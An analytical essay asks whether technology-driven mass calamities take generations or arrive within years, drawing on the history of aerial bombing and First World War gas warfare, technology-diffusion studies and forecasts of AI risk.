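# Do technology-driven mass calamities unfold over generations or within years?

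## What counts as a technology-driven calamity, and when its clock starts

A technology-driven calamity is mass death, or harm on a comparable scale, that would have been much smaller without a particular technology. Examples include the bombing of cities in the Second World War and deaths from cigarettes. Forecasters disagree about how quickly such calamities come, and the technology now in dispute is artificial intelligence (AI). Some hold that new technologies do mass harm only over generations, so a sudden catastrophe from a new one is unlikely. Others reply that some past calamities were fast, and that the slow ones are a poor guide to what a new technology might do.

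The lag between an invention and mass harm matters to a forecaster because it gives people time to act. If the lag is usually several decades, small accidents will probably come first, and regulators, courts and engineers can learn from them. A forecaster can then put a low probability on disaster in the next ten years and reconsider if the accidents get worse. If the lag is usually a year or two, waiting for evidence is risky because most precautions have to be in place before anything goes wrong.

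"Slow" can describe three different periods, though. Onset lag is the time from a stated starting point, such as the invention, to the first mass harm. Duration is how long the harm continues once it begins. Latency is the delay between one person's exposure to something harmful and the visible injury.

These intervals vary independently. An air raid can have an onset lag of decades, counted from the invention of the aeroplane, but end within an afternoon, with the wounded visible at once. Cigarettes have a long latency, so a smoker may feel well for decades before the disease shows. A long onset lag gives people time to respond, provided something visible goes wrong on a small scale first. A long latency mostly reduces that time, since many more people already carry the injury when the first cases appear, and ending the exposure may come too late for them. Slow harm of the kind cigarettes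 cause is therefore not much reason for comfort.

### Choosing a start and an end

An onset lag is the time between two dates, and each can be chosen in several ways. The clock can start with the scientific discovery behind a technology, the first working device, the first use for the harmful purpose, widespread use, or the technology's arrival in a place that did not have it. It can stop at the first mass harm, at the peak of the harm, or when people recognise it as harm.

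Some of these dates are much firmer than others. Inventions and first uses usually have a specific day and place. The date of wide use depends on what share of armies or households counts as wide, and the date of first mass harm depends on how many deaths count as mass harm. Recognition can come before or after the harm. It came long afterwards with cigarettes, but many people expected the worst from bombers beforehand.

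The right starting point depends on how widely the technology is already used. The lag from invention is useful for estimating how soon a new invention could lead to a calamity. Once millions of people use the technology, that lag is largely irrelevant, and the lag from wide use is more useful.

### The bombing of cities from the air

Aerial bombing is a useful case because its dates are unusually clear. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903 and stayed in the air for less than a minute, as Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) recounts. Eight years later, Italy went to war with the Ottoman Empire in Libya and shipped all nine of its army's aircraft to Tripoli. On 1 November 1911, a second lieutenant named Gavotti flew one of them over the oasis of Ain Zara and dropped a bomb by hand on a military camp. He had written home before the flight, in a letter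 quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *The World's First Warplane* (2011), "Today I have decided to throw bombs from the aeroplane."

A quarter of a century later, German and Italian aircraft fighting for Franco's side in the Spanish Civil War carried out one of the best-known air raids on a European town. They bombed the Basque town of Guernica for about three hours on 26 April 1937. Estimates of the dead run from about 150 to more than 1,600. British and American bombers killed up to 41,000 people in raids on Hamburg between 24 July and 3 August 1943.

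The table gives the lag between each pair of dates, calculated by subtracting the calendar years except where the months matter. One start date, July 1936, is of the "arrival in a new place" kind, because that is when Germany began sending air units to Spain.

| Clock starts at | to first bombs, 1911 | to Guernica, 1937 | to Hamburg, 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | 8 years | 34 years | 40 years |
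| First bombs from an aeroplane, 1911 | – | 26 years | 32 years |
| German air units arrive in Spain, 1936 | – | 9 months | 7 years |
| Guernica, 1937 | – | – | 6 years |

The same history yields a lag of forty years or nine months, and both figures are correct. Someone who thinks the harm comes slowly can cite the top right-hand cell, while someone who thinks it comes fast can say that a modern air force wrecked a town less than a year after it reached a war.

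The end points are less certain than they look in the table. Guernica is the famous raid, but the same air forces had killed around 250 people in nearby Durango less than four weeks earlier, which is more than the lowest estimate for Guernica. If "mass harm" means a thousand deaths, the safer date is March 1938, when three days of raids on Barcelona killed between 1,000 and 1,300 people. A threshold of ten thousand moves the date into the Second World War, lengthening the lag further. After Hamburg, American raids destroyed about 40% of the built-up area of sixty-six Japanese cities, and putting the peak in 1945 would add two years to the right-hand column.

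Bombing had an onset lag of decades, but it was consistently fast by the other measures of speed. Its duration was three hours at Guernica and eleven days at Hamburg, and blast wounds have almost no latency.

They did not produce much correction either. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian of technology David Edgerton writes that airmen before the Second World War already believed war from the air would be devastating and decisive, and that this belief led to the Allied bombing of Europe and Japan. People had time and a warning, but air forces took the warning as a reason to build bombers. This is a single military case in which harm was the purpose, so it may not generalize well to products that nobody wants to be dangerous. But it weakens the assumption that a long lag leads to a remedy.

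### Dating a technology by its use

Edgerton objects more generally to dating a technology's effects from its invention or first use, as the usual timelines do when they enter flight at 1903, nuclear power at 1945 and the internet at 1965. Use typically peaks decades later. Steam power was more important in 1900 than in 1800, both absolutely and relative to other sources of power, and the world burned more coal in 2000 than in 1950. Edgerton finds the same mistake behind a puzzle for economists late in the twentieth century, when rich countries grew more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s despite widespread talk of a revolution in information technology. One response was that the revolution had been misdated, perhaps by many decades.

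Edgerton is writing about importance in general, but the argument applies fairly directly to calamities. A machine has to be used to cause harm, and the harm usually grows with the number in use. Italy had nine aircraft in Libya in 1911. By 1945 the United States had built roughly 4,000 B-29 bombers for the war against Japan alone. Much of the forty years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the bombing of Hamburg went into improving aircraft and building more of them.

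Dating by use does not clearly support either side of the dispute. It explains why lags counted from invention are long, which fits the view that mass harm takes generations. But it also implies that the lag is largely the time the technology took to improve and spread. If a technology did both quickly, most of the lag would disappear, and a forecaster would learn less from the technology's age than from how many people use it and how fast that number is growing.

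Wide use also doesn't make a technology responsible for an outcome. Edgerton, following economic historians, measures a technology's significance by the difference between using it and using the best alternative. Robert Fogel compared American railways with canals and wagons in this way and found that railways added less than 5% to output in 1890, which a fast-growing economy would have made up in a year or two. The phrase "much smaller without a particular technology" in the definition of a calamity requires the same comparison. The bombing of Hamburg in July 1943 easily meets this test, because no Allied army was near the city and only aircraft could have done that damage.

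The German V-2 rocket is harder to classify. Its strikes killed around 5,000 people, and at least 10,000 slave labourers died producing it. Yet all the V-2s together had less destructive power than one large air raid on a city, so as a weapon the rocket added very little to what bombers could already do. The definition leaves it to judgment whether to attribute the labourers' deaths to the rocket or to a regime that would have worked them to death on something else.

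Edgerton acknowledges that dating a technology by its use does not work for the American nuclear arsenal of the Cold War. The arsenal was too powerful to use, and at that point, he writes, "we have to throw away our use criterion of significance". A forecaster who measured the danger of nuclear weapons by how often states have fired them in war since 1945 would put it at zero. The same problem arises with any technology whose worst outcome requires a single event rather than millions of users.

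### How a threshold can settle the answer

How large and how fast an event must be to count as a calamity can matter as much as the dates. A clear example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years (Rose Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?*, 2023). At today's population, that is over 800 million people, about twenty thousand times the number killed in Hamburg.

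In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the organisers spent probably six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for anything between annoyance and human extinction. The precise definitions did not bring agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

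But a five-year window assumes part of the answer, because it counts only calamities that kill quickly. Scott Alexander, discussing the results in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), doubts that anything in recorded history clearly qualifies. By his figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over a few decades. Spread evenly over thirty years, a 20% loss is little more than 3% in any five. Deaths cluster, so one bad stretch might have crossed the line, but two of the worst calamities on record could fail the test only because they lasted too long.

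For the same reason, the organisers asked how far the planet would warm but not how likely a climate catastrophe was. Climate experts had advised them that the effects would be too slow to meet the five-year test, and had also put the chance of extinction from climate change extremely low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster 9%. Those are forecasts of fast calamities, so a person who expected technology to kill a billion people at a steady rate over the century could consistently have answered "almost zero".

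A deadline can have a similar effect. In a later study, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, the institute had 22 people discuss AI at length. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of very bad outcomes, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Karger reads this as a disagreement about timing. That seems largely right, although the broader set of outcomes must account for some of the convergence.

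Thresholds and starting points affect the forecast through the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use the base rate as a first guess about the next case. Alexander gives the example of natural plagues. Centuries of records suggest about a 25% chance per century of a sufficiently large plague, or about 20% for the years that remained until 2100. The tournament's experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%. Alexander finds both reasonable, since most of the centuries in the reference class lacked modern medicine.

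The right reference class is much less obvious for a new technology. Edgerton points out that most inventions never come into use, so a class of all inventions gives a base rate of calamity close to zero, while a class of weapons that armies adopted gives a far higher one. The base rate also depends on how each case is coded. A forecaster might use four past technologies to estimate how often mass harm comes within ten years. Starting the clock for bombing with the German aircraft in Spain, rather than with the Wright brothers, changes it from a slow case to a fast one and raises the base rate by 25 percentage points.

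## The case that mass harm takes generations

The usual argument for slow harm rests more on how technologies spread than on how anyone classifies a handful of past calamities. A discovery has to become a working device, then a product that people can use. Enough people then have to adopt it and rearrange their work around it. On this view, mass harm requires mass use, and each step toward it takes years in which people can notice problems and respond.

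The business scholar Amar Bhidé (2024), in *The boring truth about AI*, complains that experts who put AI on a par with nuclear annihilation "ignore the gradual, diffused nature of technological development". In his account, steam engines, aeroplanes, computers, the internet and antibiotics all evolved through a "protracted, massively multiplayer game" that nobody could direct from above. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, and they see its risks, like its benefits, "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". Much of their argument depends on that last claim, because slow adoption would protect nobody if development alone could cause mass harm.

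None of these writers states a general law that calamities take generations. The law follows only if their account holds for every technology and harm grows with deployment. Sceptical forecasters of AI risk reason similarly.

### From discovery to reorganised work

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy estimates that the first wait, between a basic discovery and its technological effects, is about twenty years in economies like the United States. Some researchers have looked for changes in research funding that match later changes in productivity in related industries. Others have measured the age of the academic papers that patents cite. Both methods give roughly twenty years, which Clancy treats as a rule of thumb.

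Other estimates are similar, although they measure different intervals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and longer if there are many false starts. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations intellectual property agency WIPO, puts the average time between a scientific article's publication and the first patent to cite it at ten years.

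A device that works can still need long development before it is useful. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress lists some gaps he considers normal. More than fifty years separated Thomas Newcomen's steam engine from James Watt's, and a similar period separated Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism from the electrical systems of Edison and Westinghouse. Penicillin took more than a decade to go from Alexander Fleming's mould to a drug. Bhidé attributes such delays to the "many unanticipated problems" that developers have to find and overcome one at a time.

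Narayanan and Kapoor give a modern example, comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, and data from those drives improved the software. But each round put people on real roads at risk, so companies could not expand it quickly, and the process took over two decades.

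Adoption and reorganisation come last. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical case from the economic historian Paul David's study of factory electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners found that electrification saved little until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Adding Crawford's gap between Faraday and Edison gives about ninety years from the laboratory to the transformed factory.

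### What people do with the time

A long delay is reassuring only if people use it to make the technology safer. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which firms once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. The firms did so because somebody else bore the cost, and they stopped once regulation made them bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor see self-driving cars as a recent success of the same kind. Cruise, which deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

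Some economic theory also supports the idea that time helps. Clancy reviews growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people care less about each extra bit of consumption as they get richer, but still care about survival. A society that grows richer for several decades therefore devotes more of its income and research to safety. Health's share of American research spending has indeed risen. In Aschenbrenner's model, though, growth also raises the yearly risk of catastrophe until society has spent enough on safety, so the caution could come too late.

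The historical cases are also limited, because small early harms seem to lead to correction mainly when people can trace them to their source. Steamboats and mines became safer after accidents that were each small enough for the rest of society to learn from, and whose causes were fairly clear. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause and regulators have acted slowly. They add that in the early decades of the car, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

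### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor add a distinction between four stages that discussions of AI often run together. "Invention" is the development of new methods, such as large language models. "Innovation" is the development of products that use those methods, "adoption" is the decision to use a product, and "diffusion" is its wider spread through society. In a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan matches each stage to a different measure. Benchmarks measure methods, and trials with working professionals measure whether products help. Surveys track early adoption, and economic statistics eventually show diffusion. Passing the bar exam is a benchmark result, so it is only weak evidence that law firms can hand a model their work.

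The argument's main strength is that it does not require AI research to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", so a series of surprising lab results would not refute it. In their view, a loop between innovation and diffusion limits the speed. Developers learn what is wrong with a product by watching people use it, and people use it more once developers have fixed it.

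Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this loop is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. A firm can try out a translation tool on millions of users and correct it within days, but it cannot do the same with a drug or a car. Society would not accept the casualties, and they think it should not. This is probably the most important step in the slow view of accidents, since it implies that the uses most able to kill people spread last.

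Generative AI appears to have spread faster than personal computers. About 40% of American adults took it up within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a free website is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer. Narayanan's slides put generative AI use at 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which is consistent with their reply, although the figures cover only the first couple of years.

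The essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome but gives no probabilities, and a median reveals little about how often bad exceptions occur. They concede that rapid adoption in consequential tasks could outpace regulators, but by April 2025 they had seen no example of it. They also leave out military AI, a large omission for anyone forecasting calamities, because it involves secret capabilities and dynamics of its own.

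### Nuclear weapons as the exception

The atomic bomb is the obvious counterexample, but Bhidé argues that it misleads people. The summary of his original article describes AI as "less like nuclear weapons than like many other slowly evolving technologies". He calls the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, an exception. This fits his account of how most technologies develop, through the uncoordinated efforts of many firms and customers, because a single government directed the project towards a single goal.

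Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the comparison, at least for accidents with civilian AI, and think nuclear power is the better analogy. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, and many countries turned against nuclear power because people near the stations bore the danger of an accident.

Setting the bomb aside makes sense when asking how a typical technology develops, but less sense when asking how soon a technology could cause a calamity, because a calamity may well come from an untypical one. Bhidé's list of gradual technologies also includes the aeroplane, which was used to bomb Hamburg. He acknowledges that armed forces have used aircraft since the First World War, but adds that "life goes on", because advanced societies have found legal and political ways to contain such conflicts. So far, that is correct as a claim about the survival of civilisation, but it is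 compatible with a great deal of mass death.

### How long countries wait for a technology

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the best-known statistical support for slow diffusion. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The technologies include steamships, railways, telephones, cars, electricity, personal computers and the internet. None is a weapon, although armies have used most of them.

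Nobody kept a record of when each country first used each technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of the usage curve. Leaving out adjustments for national income, their equation for the logarithm of a country's use of a technology in year *t* is

a + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

where *T* is the year of adoption. The adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention. The useful part is the last term, because its slope shrinks as the years since adoption go by. Five years after adoption ln(t − T) rises by about 0.2 a year, and fifty years after adoption by about 0.02. If growth in a country's use is steep and slowing sharply, the country probably started recently. If the curve is already nearly straight, it probably started long ago. Comin and Hobijn estimate *b* and *c* from American data, which they trust most, and then find the *a* and *T* that best fit each other country.

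For merchant steam and motor ships, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lag is 25 years for the United States and 171 for Nigeria. The dates are estimated from fitted curves rather than port records, and some estimates are impossible. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, which put the average lag at 47 years, almost a third of the country–technology pairs had estimated adoption dates more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn dropped those pairs.

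Later studies of more technologies find similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) covers 25 technologies and finds an average of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for WIPO by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 and finds an average of 41 years. All three studies are only partly independent, since they share much of their data and use similar models.

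However, the average of about 45 years measures how long countries took to start using a technology, not the time to the first mass harm. It overestimates that time by giving Nigeria the same weight as the United States, since a calamity could begin in whichever country adopts first. But it also underestimates it, because mass use may come much later than a country's first use. It is hard to say which error is larger.

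### Shrinking lags

The same research contains an objection to the slow view, which is that newer technologies have reached countries sooner. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented, or 43 years over a century of inventions. The lag shrank at nearly the same pace before and after 1950, so computers did not start the trend. Crawford also expects shorter waits for newer inventions. Waits of several decades do not surprise him for inventions of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but for recent ones he mentions only "many years."

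The table gives some of Fink and colleagues' average lags. For the first four rows, the starting events come from Comin and Hobijn's draft.

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | First US steamboat patent, 1788 | 119 years |
| Passenger railways | First regular service, 1825 | 78 years |
| Cars | Daimler's first motor vehicle, 1885 | 39 years |
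| Passenger aviation | Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | 28 years |
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 years |
| 3G mobile networks | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 years |

The choice of starting event exaggerates the contrast. The lag for solar power is measured from a laboratory device, while the lags for mobile networks are measured from a commercial launch, after the slow work of turning an idea into a product. Electric cars have the opposite problem, since they were on the roads around 1900. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Brooks dates the first computational models of neurons, a distant ancestor of such systems, to 1943, and counting from there gives a lag of 79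 years.

A defender of the slow view can therefore say that generative AI, like other technologies, took generations to develop. But that development has already happened, so only adoption and reorganisation can still delay mass harm.

It is less clear whether those later steps have become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "adoption is about software use, not availability", and that people change their habits slowly even when a product is free. Clancy cites an earlier study by Comin and Mestieri, which found that new technologies reached countries sooner than old ones had but may have taken longer to spread widely within them. Fink and colleagues find the same divergence for older technologies but a reversal for mobile networks, which developing economies use about as intensively as rich ones, or more so.

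WIPO explains that a technology spreads quickly when it can use existing infrastructure, as chatbots use the internet. Technologies that need new equipment or regulatory approval still often face long waits. Genetically modified crops, for example, take about 16.5 years on average from discovery to approval. So the slow view holds up fairly well for physical technologies, but the historical average is a poor guide for software.

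### Harms need not spread the way benefits do

Even a perfect measure of adoption might be a poor guide to total harm, which is roughly the number of users multiplied by the harm each one does. A careless driver kills a few people at most, so cars could kill on a mass scale only after millions of people had bought them, but a weapon that kills a hundred thousand people at a time needs only one user. The diffusion argument explains why the number of users grows slowly, but it doesn't show that the harm each user can do is limited.

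Clancy's report builds this difference into its model. It asks whether faster science is good for people if science also makes it easier to engineer deadly viruses. For the benefits, Clancy adds 54 years of worldwide diffusion to the twenty years it takes science to become technology, so today's science benefits the average person after 74 years. The 54 is a compromise between the roughly 60 years average world income takes to catch up with the richest scientific countries and the roughly 48 years life expectancy takes. The danger could begin as soon as a country at the scientific frontier has the technology, because an engineered virus would cross borders in weeks or months. Working back from the tournament forecasts described earlier, Clancy starts the danger in about fifteen years. In the model, the average person therefore lives with the risk for almost sixty years before benefiting from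 today's science.

This is an assumption about one kind of technology, and engineered viruses are close to the worst case. But it comes from the same report as the twenty-year rule, and it shows that a person can accept the slow view's whole account of diffusion and still expect some harms to come early.

Supporters of the slow view can partly reply that weapons also have to get from an idea to a working product. Clancy cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on bioweapons, which found that the main obstacle for their makers had been the difficulty of the biological research, more than access to materials. He expects AI to lower that barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences at a later stage, for instance by screening purchases needed to make a bioweapon. Difficult research or purchase screening could delay even a very small group.

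A weapon with few users doesn't need the public to adopt it or institutions to reorganise around it, so the reply doesn't justify counting the long wait for either. By Clancy's figures, that leaves about twenty years from the discovery, rather than 74. If the science behind the weapon were already fifteen years old, the same rule of thumb would put the weapon about five years away.

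## The case that mass harm can arrive within years

The case for fast harm starts from weapons that need only a few users. Its proponents can accept nearly all the research on how slowly technologies spread, without settling the dispute over how fast AI is spreading. They think forecasters of calamities should look first at harms that don't depend on adoption by ordinary customers.

### Four ways around slow diffusion

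Governments can shorten development with a crash programme, a state-funded effort that takes a technology from science to use without waiting for a market. Firms usually have to find customers, learn what they want and raise money for the next attempt. A state that wants a weapon is its own customer, so it can pay for several designs at once and start building factories before any design works. The atomic bomb is the usual example. But money cannot replace a missing discovery, so a crash programme is fast only when the basic science is ready.

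Harm can also arrive through infrastructure that people built for something else. Chatbots spread over the existing internet, and an army can fire a new kind of shell from guns it already owns. Building that infrastructure was slow, but it happened earlier, so the new technology's onset lag does not include it.

Viruses and computer worms can spread quickly because they use the people or machines they infect to make more copies, without anyone having to build each one. If infections double every three days, one case becomes more than a billion in ninety days. Real outbreaks slow down well before that, as people change their behaviour and fewer of them remain to infect, but they can still be very fast. The historian Antoine Prost counts more than 38,000 American soldiers who died of illness in the First World War without ever leaving the United States, and influenza hit that army especially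 hard (Prost (2014), in *War Losses*). That virus was not made by people, however, and no undisputed technology-driven calamity has yet come about through self-copying, so the evidence here is mostly natural epidemics and reasoning about how they spread.

War removes much of the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow dangerous uses. An army at war accepts casualties among its own soldiers and tries to inflict them on the enemy. It also faces the risk that the enemy may get a new weapon first.

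These routes can combine, and poison gas in the First World War used every one except self-copying.

### From a suggestion to a gas attack

In September 1914, a few weeks into the war, Max Bauer, an officer in the German high command, suggested using chemicals against enemy troops. The army's chief, Erich von Falkenhayn, set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers. The committee's first products, shells filled with irritants, had no useful effect on the British at Neuve-Chapelle in October or on the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915 (Faith 2016, *Gas Warfare*). At Bolimów it was so cold that the tear gas hardly evaporated.

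Falkenhayn then asked for something lethal. Fritz Haber, who ran a leading chemistry institute in Berlin, proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. Haber wanted to fire it in shells, but the army was short of them, so soldiers would release the gas from cylinders and let the wind carry it.

In January the army tried to test chlorine at a proving ground near Cologne, but gave up because the gas was too dangerous and decided to test it in battle instead. Similar danger slowed the testing of self-driving cars, but here it led the army to skip the trial altogether.

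The gas units reached the front near Ypres, Belgium, in February 1915 and called off seven attempts because the wind was unsuitable. On 22 April they opened 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometres of trench. The cloud killed more than 1,000 French and Algerian soldiers within minutes and injured about 4,000 more, according to *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008). German commanders had doubted the weapon so much that they had no reserves ready to advance through the gap in the Allied line.

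The onset lag was therefore about seven months from Bauer's suggestion, or three from the abandoned test. As with the bombing of cities, people had foreseen the danger years earlier but did not prevent it. At the Hague conference of 1899, governments had promised not to use projectiles whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany used cylinders instead, which let it claim that it had kept to the wording.

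### Escalation and the dye industry

France and Britain first retaliated with gas on 25 September 1915 (Zoghlami, 2021, *Franco-British responses to chemical warfare 1915–8*). The British attacked at Loos in almost still air, and in the first three days their own gas injured more than 2,600 of their men and killed seven. Each side then looked for gases that the other's masks would not stop.

| Gas | History before the war | First German attack | First Allied use |
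|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Bleaching and water treatment | April 1915 | September 1915 |
| Phosgene | Ingredient in making dyes | December 1915 | February 1916 |
| Mustard gas | Known in laboratories | July 1917 | June 1918 (France), September 1918 (Britain) |

Mustard gas, an oily liquid, was the most effective of the three at causing injuries. It burns skin as well as lungs, so a mask alone gives poor protection, and it can stay on the ground for days. In its first three weeks of use, it caused over 14,000 British casualties, more than all earlier gas attacks on the British combined. It accounted for 77% of the roughly 161,000 gas cases that British clearing stations admitted from July 1917, and these mustard gas cases made up about two-thirds of Britain's gas casualties for the whole war. Faith's claim that phosgene caused most of the war's gas casualties therefore does not seem to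 be true of the British.

The chemists invented very little. Haber told Allied investigators after the war that other people had synthesised and studied all the important poisons before 1914. Chemists may have made mustard gas as early as 1822, and a reliable method followed in 1886, according to *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent*. The lag before its first use in the war, in 1917, was therefore 95 or 31 years, and a defender of the slow view could fairly use either figure.

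But German firms spent most of that time on work unrelated to weapons, building an industry that made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes. When the war cut them off from export markets, they had idle plants and experienced chemists. A factory that made dyes or drugs could make war gases with fairly small changes in ingredients and conditions. Haber's institute, which grew to about 1,500 people by 1917, focused on testing poisons and developing masks, and left production to the firms.

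The Allies' experience shows how much existing industry mattered. They had the same motive as Germany and could analyse captured shells, and British chemists identified mustard gas within days of the first attack. But Britain had begun the war making about a tenth as much chlorine as Germany, and France, which had lost factories to the German invasion, had to build new chlorine plants, reaching ten by 1917. Although both countries knew what mustard gas was, France needed eleven months to use its own and Britain needed fourteen. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* also lists a developed chemical industry among the conditions for gas warfare, along with advanced science and the size of the war. The shortage of ammunition and the deadlock in the trenches were the immediate causes.

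Gas is therefore good evidence that harm can come within months when a state is in a hurry and the science and factories already exist. It gives much less reason to expect sudden harm from a technology that still needs its own factories.

### How large the harm was

Fitzgerald puts the toll at more than 1.3 million casualties, including about 90,000 deaths. Those deaths are more than twice the number killed at Hamburg, but just under 1% of the roughly 10.06 million military deaths that Prost estimates for the whole war. In the French army, shells caused 60% of wounds and bullets 34%.

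Faith calls the data on gas casualties "inherently inaccurate" and lists dependable totals only for Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Those totals add up to 496,000 casualties, so more than half of the 1.3 million comes from weaker estimates for other armies. Official counts also leave out men who died of their injuries after leaving the army. Even if the true number of deaths were double, gas would account for less than 2% of the total.

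Quick defences helped limit the harm from gas. British troops had some protection within three weeks of Ypres, and the army issued 2.5 million chemically treated hoods in June 1915. By January 1917 every British soldier had a mask that stopped most gases. This supports the slow view's confidence in correction, because people found an effective response even to a surprise weapon once they could see what it did.

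The Russian army fared worse. The chemist Vladimir Ipatieff, who ran Russia's chemical effort, recalled that the first German cylinder attack there, in May 1915, poisoned seven or eight thousand men in one night and that most of them died. Historians dispute the Russian figures, but Russia was slow to make and distribute masks, and its heavy losses continued. Germany brought the gas to the Russian front, but Russia had to make and deliver its own masks. Clancy assumes the same asymmetry when modeling engineered viruses.

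Gas may not fully meet the definition of a technology-driven calamity. Generals turned to it because they lacked shells and could not break through. Without gas they would have attacked by other means, and some of the 90,000 people it killed would have died anyway. The injuries are easier to attribute to gas, since mustard gas disabled far more people than it killed.

Haber's earlier work on ammonia may be a much bigger example of fast harm than gas. The Haber–Bosch process uses nitrogen from the air to make ammonia, the starting point for both fertiliser and explosives. Germany had it working on an industrial scale only just before the war. The British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, and historians commonly hold that without the new process the army would have run out of munitions in 1915. If so, a new civilian technology that nobody at the time would have classified as a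 weapon prolonged the war by about three years, and its share of the deaths would run into the millions. That is a large "if", because Germany might have found other supplies or fought more sparingly.

### A century in ten years

Poison gas came quickly because dye chemists had already done decades of groundwork. Some people expect AI to make such groundwork much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade.

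They compare the growth of human and AI research. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. For AI, they estimate that the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these increase the amount of AI research labour 25-fold a year. This adds little to total research while AI does only a small share of it. But if AI came to do as much research as all human scientists, and the trend held for one more year, the combined effort would grow about thirteenfold.

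MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days in 1962, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

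Faster technological progress is dangerous because some things, including people's thinking, do not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, history would turn out the same, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the problem to technology advancing at its normal rate while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in a footnote that this may be because the regulator must announce such meetings at least fifteen days in advance. In a world moving ten times faster, those fifteen days would contain five months of events.

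This implies that societies could no longer rely on learning from mistakes over a lifetime, and would need to settle some rules and powers in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall. They think AI advisers might help people decide well, although human thinking and official schedules would still impose limits.

The history of gas warfare suggests that some institutions speed up much more easily than others. An army that was losing men found a way to make masks in weeks. The British cabinet needed several meetings to approve retaliation, and the British military took two months to find a chlorine supplier. Governments took until 1925, ten years after Ypres, to agree the Geneva Protocol against gas warfare, and a full ban on chemical weapons took effect only in 1997. Emergency engineering may therefore cope with a compressed decade fairly well,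 but agreements between rivals probably would not.

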